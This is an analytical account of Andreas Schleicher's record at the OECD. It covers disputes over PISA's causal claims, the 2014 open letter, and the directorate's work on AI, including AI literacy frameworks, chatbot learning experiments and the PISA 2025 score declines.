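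Schleicher's testimony to the House of Commons Education Committee in March 2014 is a good test of Schneider's charge. The MPs were studying academies, which are state-funded schools outside local-authority control. Schleicher told them that systems which give schools more autonomy tend to perform better. The chair, Graham Stuart, asked whether schools might be like a successful business, which may loosen its control over branches because they are already doing well. Schleicher agreed that cross-sectional data like PISA's cannot settle cause and effect. Later in the hearing, however, he said that decisions made in schools were the only ones with "a measurable impact on outcomes", which is a causal claim that PISA can't support, for the reason he had already given.

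Another MP, Pat Glass, asked about a criticism by the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment that PISA mixes up private schools with autonomous state schools. Schleicher replied that in countries such as France a school's autonomy depends mainly on whether it is private, and that many of the patterns disappear if one leaves this difference out. He meant this as a defence of his method, but it supports the critics, because private schools differ from state schools in much more than autonomy, including which pupils they attract. If the patterns depend on private schools, they provide little evidence of what autonomy would do for an English state school.

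Kay, a British economist who praised the OECD's team as scholarly and objective, drew the opposite lesson from PISA, noting that the countries with the best results mostly rely on strong central direction. Schleicher would answer that Japan is centralised on paper but leaves its schools much freedom in how they teach. Still, if two sympathetic readers can disagree about whether central control is good for schools, the data do not settle the question. Schneider was right about advice of this kind, but his criticism is weaker against purely descriptive findings, such as the one about teachers' skills.

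### The open letter of 2014

A more public attack came on 6 May 2014, a few weeks after Ischinger had left, when Meyer and Zahedi (2014) addressed *An Open Letter* to Schleicher. About 120 people from 12 countries signed with them at first. Heinz-Dieter Meyer, who taught education policy at the State University of New York in Albany, and Katie Zahedi, a school principal, wrote that PISA had led governments to look for quick fixes and neglect what is hard to measure, such as moral, civic and artistic development. They also said the OECD favours the economic purpose of schools and, unlike UNESCO, has no clear mandate to improve education. They asked the OECD to consider skipping the next round, but the 2015 test went ahead.

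The OECD published an unsigned reply. Its best answer was to the claim that PISA harms children through more and longer multiple-choice tests. Only a small share of pupils take the two-hour test, none would take it twice, and only about a third of the questions are multiple-choice. This refutes the idea that PISA itself wears pupils out. But Meyer and Zahedi had also blamed PISA for encouraging governments to test more, citing Race to the Top as an example. The OECD did not address that charge. Schleicher himself has confirmed that PISA influenced the programme, but not that it caused the extra testing.

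The OECD replied that its mandate comes from its member countries, much as UNESCO's does, and that a board of their representatives makes the decisions about PISA. This answers the legal point well, but it is a weaker answer to the demand that parents, teachers and scholars from other fields should have a say. It also leaves out the many participating countries that are not members.

The OECD only partly answered the charge that PISA is too narrow. It said that PISA also covers pupils' attitudes, motivation and social and emotional life, and that league tables make up less than 1% of its reports. Both points may be true, but newspapers and ministers pay most attention to the tables, so it matters little how few pages the tables fill.

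The OECD said nothing suggested that PISA had caused quick fixes, and it pointed to steady progress in Poland and Germany. Meyer countered that between 2006 and 2012 Germany had gained an average of 10 points while Finland, a three-time leader, had lost 22. Neither side's examples settle the question, because changes in scores don't show whether a government was thinking about the long term. The OECD also credited German reforms with much of the decline in the effect of social background there between 2003 and 2012. It had no comparison with a Germany that had not reformed, so this was the kind of claim Schneider had complained about.

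In his rejoinder, Meyer also accused the OECD of inflating Shanghai's results by letting its schools leave out migrant workers' children. Schleicher had faced the same question from MPs two months earlier. He conceded that China's residence rules kept some of these children out of upper secondary school, but said that poor and migrant children who did take the test far outperformed similar children in Britain. That is relevant, but the missing children might have done worse, and nobody can tell from the scores of those who took the test.

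The other problem was Pearson, an education company that had won a contract to work on PISA 2015 and also sold tests and teaching services to American schools. The OECD had already said that it chose contractors by open tender and published the results of all PISA work. Meyer then pointed out that Schleicher sat on Pearson's advisory board, a concern that even a fair tender might not resolve. Meyer asked the OECD to disclose such ties, which was reasonable whether or not the post had influenced any decision.

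### Honours

He won awards despite the dispute. The McGraw Prize, an American education award, lists him as its 2014 winner in the Global category. The University of Heidelberg had made him an honorary professor in its Faculty of Behavioural and Cultural Studies in 2006. He also holds the Theodor Heuss Prize, named after West Germany's first president. The OECD's biography says he received it for "exemplary democratic engagement" but doesn't give the year. In 2020 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences named him an international fellow.

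## How did AI enter the directorate's agenda, and what does he say about it?

The directorate first took up AI as a question about adults and their jobs. For *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), Stuart Elliott, an analyst at the OECD, asked 11 computer scientists to judge which questions from the Survey of Adult Skills computers could answer with 2016 technology. He compared their judgements with the scores of real workers, and with how often those workers used reading, arithmetic and computer problem-solving in their jobs. Only 13% of workers used these skills every day and were clearly better at them than computers.

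The figure is based on experts' opinions, since nobody ran a program on the questions. A system that could answer them might also have been too expensive or unreliable for an employer in 2016. That year, the experts thought computers could answer about 55% of the literacy questions. When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, the estimate rose to about 80%.

The work grew into a project on AI and the future of skills, which published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. These rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and vision. Each scale has five levels, and at the fifth AI matches people. The OECD rated the systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving and social interaction. AI has improved so much since then that at least the problem-solving rating is out of date. The OECD's *Future of education and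 skills* now describes AI as starting to outpace humans in reading, mathematics and scientific reasoning, roughly the three subjects PISA tests.

Schleicher's staff and outside experts produced these ratings. His own argument, which he had already made in *World Class*, was about automation and routine skills. In June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Schleicher (2022) repeated it on the Royal Society's website, warning that schools were in danger of educating "second-class robots, not first-class humans".

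His staff's findings are more awkward for PISA than that slogan. Schleicher contrasts routine skills with the harder ones that PISA is supposed to measure, but if AI is good at both, schools can no longer use the contrast to decide what to teach. In the OECD's *Foreword* to the 2025 results, he puts his hopes in people's ability to think about their own thinking, build relationships, make ethical judgements and create new things. PISA's main scores don't cover relationships or ethical judgement, which are close to the "human qualities" that his father said nobody could measure.

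### Teaching and testing AI literacy

By 2026 the directorate was treating AI as a school subject too. In *Using AI for education, not against it*, a March article for China Daily, Schleicher (2026) wrote that generative AI "did not knock politely on the school gate; it came in through Wi-Fi". He meant that anyone with an internet connection can use much of it for free. A ministry can decide whether to buy computers for its schools, but it has no such control over pupils' use of chatbots at home.

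The OECD and the European Commission have prepared a framework for what pupils should know about AI. The draft of May 2025 listed 22 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. For example, pupils should be able to judge whether a task is suitable for AI and whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces.

The framework is meant to inform the Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) assessment in PISA 2029. The assessment will examine whether pupils have had the chance to learn to engage "proactively and critically" with digital and AI tools, according to the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*. The OECD plans to have pupils work in a simulated environment with web pages, social media and generative AI tools. A simulation makes sense because a live chatbot could give two pupils different answers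 to the same question, and their scores would not be comparable. But the designers have to choose the simulated tools well before the test, and the real ones may have changed a lot by then.

PISA 2025 already included a related test, Learning in the Digital World. The OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), said in *International launch of PISA 2025* that only 64% of pupils were proficient in computational problem solving, based on early results. The full results are due in May 2027.

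### What experiments show about learning with chatbots

The directorate's main publication on generative AI is its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. Teachers had started using AI before there was much evidence about it. In 2024, 37% of lower-secondary teachers used it in their work, according to a summary of the report on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The OECD concludes that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use. Without them, pupils who hand tasks to it produce better work but don't really learn.

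An experiment in Turkey shows the difference. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the mathematics classes of nearly a thousand high-school pupils to three groups. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a test without any help. While practising, one group had only its books and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was told not to give away the answers.

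Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils with books, and those with the tutoring version did 127% better. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than the pupils with books. The tutoring group did about as well as the pupils with books.

The experiment assigned the tools to classes at random, so the chatbot probably caused the lower test scores. But it covered only a few sessions in one subject and didn't follow the pupils for years. It also supports tutoring software less than the practice scores suggest, because the hints avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain on the test.

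Other trials are more encouraging. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a class built around active learning. However, university students who chose physics differ from typical 15-year-olds. In ordinary school classrooms, Eames and colleagues (2026) found only small gains in mathematics from computer-assisted learning, and the pupils hardly used the software. Even a good tool may therefore have little effect on pupils who don't want to use it.

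### The PISA results of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the OECD released the results of PISA 2025, the first round since chatbots became common. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part. In *PISA 2025*, his guide to the results, Schleicher (2026) counts 20 points as roughly a year of learning. By that measure, reading scores in OECD countries have fallen by the equivalent of well over a year since 2015.

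| Subject (OECD average) | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The first column is the third minus the second, so it is approximate. Reading and mathematics scores are at their lowest since PISA began, and the latest drop in reading is the biggest between any two rounds. The OECD regards science scores as stable since 2022, despite a small change. Cormann said that one in five pupils was a low performer in all three subjects. Schleicher gives 29%, because he includes an estimate for the 15-year-olds PISA doesn't cover.

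The survey also asked pupils how often they used AI chatbots to summarise a text, do first research on a topic, draft a written assignment or, more generally, "to help me learn". Across the OECD, 46% used them at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Only 14% never or almost never used them for any of the four purposes. In Vietnam, 52% used them at least weekly to draft assignments.

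Pupils who did not use AI for specific tasks such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. Pupils who regularly drafted assignments with AI scored lower than their classmates in Canada (by 29 points) and New Zealand (by 36), but higher in Thailand (by 24) and Macao (by 21). Across the OECD, pupils who used AI once or twice a week to help them learn did about as well as those who never used it.

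### Does AI explain the lower scores?

Schleicher writes in his guide that these differences may not be causal, since struggling pupils may be more likely to rely on AI. In an invented example, 300 strong pupils would score 520 and 300 weak pupils 460, with or without AI. If 200 of the strong pupils and 100 of the weak ones never use it, the non-users average 500 and the users 480, a 20-point gap that AI did not cause.

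The pattern of use gives some reason to suspect that something like this is happening. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the main report, pupils who made moderate use of AI for summaries and research did better than those who used it for these tasks only once or twice a year. If chatbots were causing the harm, one would expect the rare users to be affected least, since such infrequent use is unlikely to make a pupil forget much science.

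Family background can't explain the gap. Pupils who don't use AI tend to come from poorer homes, which usually goes with lower scores, yet they score higher than those who do. Pupils with weak science skills may turn to AI for help, or AI itself may lower users' scores. A survey that questions each pupil only once can't separate the two explanations.

AI can explain at most part of the decline in PISA scores. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, after the previous PISA test, and by then about half of the ten-year decline in reading and more than half of the decline in mathematics had already happened. In science, the subject in which Schleicher compares AI users with non-users, the OECD average fell from 2009 to 2022 and then held steady as chatbots spread. AI could still have held back a recovery in science.

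Much of the decline in reading may also have started in primary school. OECD analysts compared PISA with PIRLS, the IEA's reading test of mostly 9- and 10-year-olds. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores followed falls in PIRLS, whose 2016 and 2021 rounds both took place before ChatGPT was released. Schleicher reports this and concludes that early childhood, home and the first years of school plausibly played a part.

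None of this rules out that AI could have made things worse since 2022. Reading scores fell as much in the last three years as in the seven before, so the decline has sped up. Pupils from the most advantaged quarter of families lost the most in reading between 2018 and 2025, and frequent AI users tend to come from better-off homes. That is consistent with AI having done some harm, but also with other changes in how these teenagers spend their time, such as more social media, and the period begins four years before ChatGPT was released.

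In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, a post on the OECD's education blog, Schleicher names many other possible causes, including screens taking the place of deeper reading, less reading for pleasure, changed attitudes to school since the pandemic, and more absence. He doubts that school closures explain much, because there is no simple link between how long schools closed and how reading changed afterwards. In his guide he adds that pupils reported making less effort on the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. If they did, that may account for part of the fall. The share of "hasty" reading, in which pupils answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025, which could come from weaker concentration or not caring about the result.

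He also worries about parents' involvement in schooling. IO+'s *Kilometers wide, centimeters deep* reports that he said active involvement almost halved between 2018 and 2022. The latest figures show a smaller drop on a different measure. The share of pupils who said their parents asked about their school day at least once a week fell from 77% in 2022 to 71% in 2025.

In his guide, Schleicher first says that the data don't explain why performance is falling, but then writes that the drops in reading "primarily reflect a decline in focus and attention". That is a reasonable guess, since pupils had most trouble with long texts, but the evidence on phones doesn't make it more certain. Pupils are somewhat less distracted in schools that ban phones, but the OECD's analysts found no corresponding change in average science or reading scores in countries where bans spread after 2022.

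### A scaffold or a crutch

In the foreword, Schleicher compares learning to sport, writing that people get fit by doing it and not by watching. He writes that pupils learn through a "productive cognitive struggle" with new material, so AI helps when it supports that struggle and does harm when it spares them the effort. He wants AI to be "a scaffold, not a crutch". The Turkish experiment fits his claim about harm well. It is weaker evidence that AI helps, because even pupils who used the tutoring version did no better on the test than those who used books and notes.

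PISA adds little to the case for purposeful use of AI. The survey recorded how often pupils used chatbots and for which tasks, which is a poor measure of how thoughtfully they used them. Schleicher points out that pupils who often use AI to learn, and who also practise judging its output at school, score slightly higher in science than those who use it rarely or never. But according to a note in the OECD's chapter, practice in judging AI output is, on average, no longer associated with higher scores after accounting for pupils' and schools' social background. Better-off pupils get more of this practice, and their background may explain their higher scores. Teaching pupils to check chatbots' answers is still sensible, but these figures don't show that it raises their scores.

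In interviews after the release he was less careful. Euronews' *Youth losing critical skills and AI 'hollowing out' capabilities, PISA founder says* (2026) puts his warning about AI in its headline, and its summary gives a decline in parental interest as another possible cause of the low scores. He told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that technology had weakened some of the more advanced learning processes (Himitian, 2026, *¿El uso de la IA explica los resultados de PISA?*). The Euronews phrase "hollowing out" suggests that young people have lost abilities they once had. PISA tests different pupils each time, so it can show that today's 15-year-olds read less well than earlier ones, but it cannot show that any individual pupil has lost a skill.

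He went furthest in Germany, where he partly blamed the use of AI for the country's weak results, according to the news report *OECD-Bildungsdirektor kritisiert bequeme Nutzung von KI* (2026). He objected to using AI as a convenience. Since 2022 German pupils had lost 15 points in reading and 11 in mathematics, against 14 and 9 across the OECD. Germany's losses were close to the OECD's, and the PISA data can't establish how much of them is due to chatbots. As with school autonomy in 2014, he made a causal claim despite acknowledging the limits of the data elsewhere.

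Countries where pupils use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but differences in use account for only 16% of the variation in scores between countries. Singapore, Japan and Estonia all score highly, though pupils use AI heavily in Singapore and lightly in the other two. The correlation also doesn't show that AI use lowers scores, because the OECD's analysts suggest that weaker school systems may have taken up AI faster to make up for their existing problems.

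### Crash-test dummies and testing grounds

On the day of the release, Schleicher also published an article in The Business Times of Singapore titled *Stop turning schoolchildren into crash-test dummies*. He makes a similar complaint in his guide, writing that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials, yet schools adopt new technology on a large scale with far less scrutiny. He asks governments to set clear rules on when and how schools should use AI, including rules on age, privacy and bias, and to provide more training for teachers. He wants teachers and pupils to use AI cautiously until there is better evidence.

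He took this lesson from Philips thirty years earlier, and it is stronger than anything he draws from the survey. Governments that took it seriously would fund many more experiments like the Turkish one, and run them for longer than a few lessons, before buying AI tools for everyone.

Some critics think that the OECD is itself part of the problem. In *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds*, published by Education International on 30 September 2026, Susan Robertson and Michele Martini examine the framework by the OECD and the European Commission and two from UNESCO, one for pupils and one for teachers. They ask whether such frameworks protect children or encourage more use of AI, which would give its makers more data. They argue that the question matters because international organisations have considerable power over national education policy, and the OECD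 and Commission framework is meant to shape a PISA test.

Schleicher would presumably agree that schools should not be testing grounds. In his guide he recommends the framework as a good starting point for rules on AI. A pupil who has learned to reject a chatbot's answer is also better protected than one who hasn't. Teachers can teach this without giving children's data to a company, by printing out a chatbot's answer and having the class look for mistakes.

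But Robertson and Martini are right to worry about the test's effect. Japan added PISA-style questions to its national exam after disappointing results, and governments may respond similarly to MAIL. For a ministry that wants a good score in 2029, the obvious step is to give pupils more practice with chatbots now, before anyone has run the trials Schleicher is asking for.
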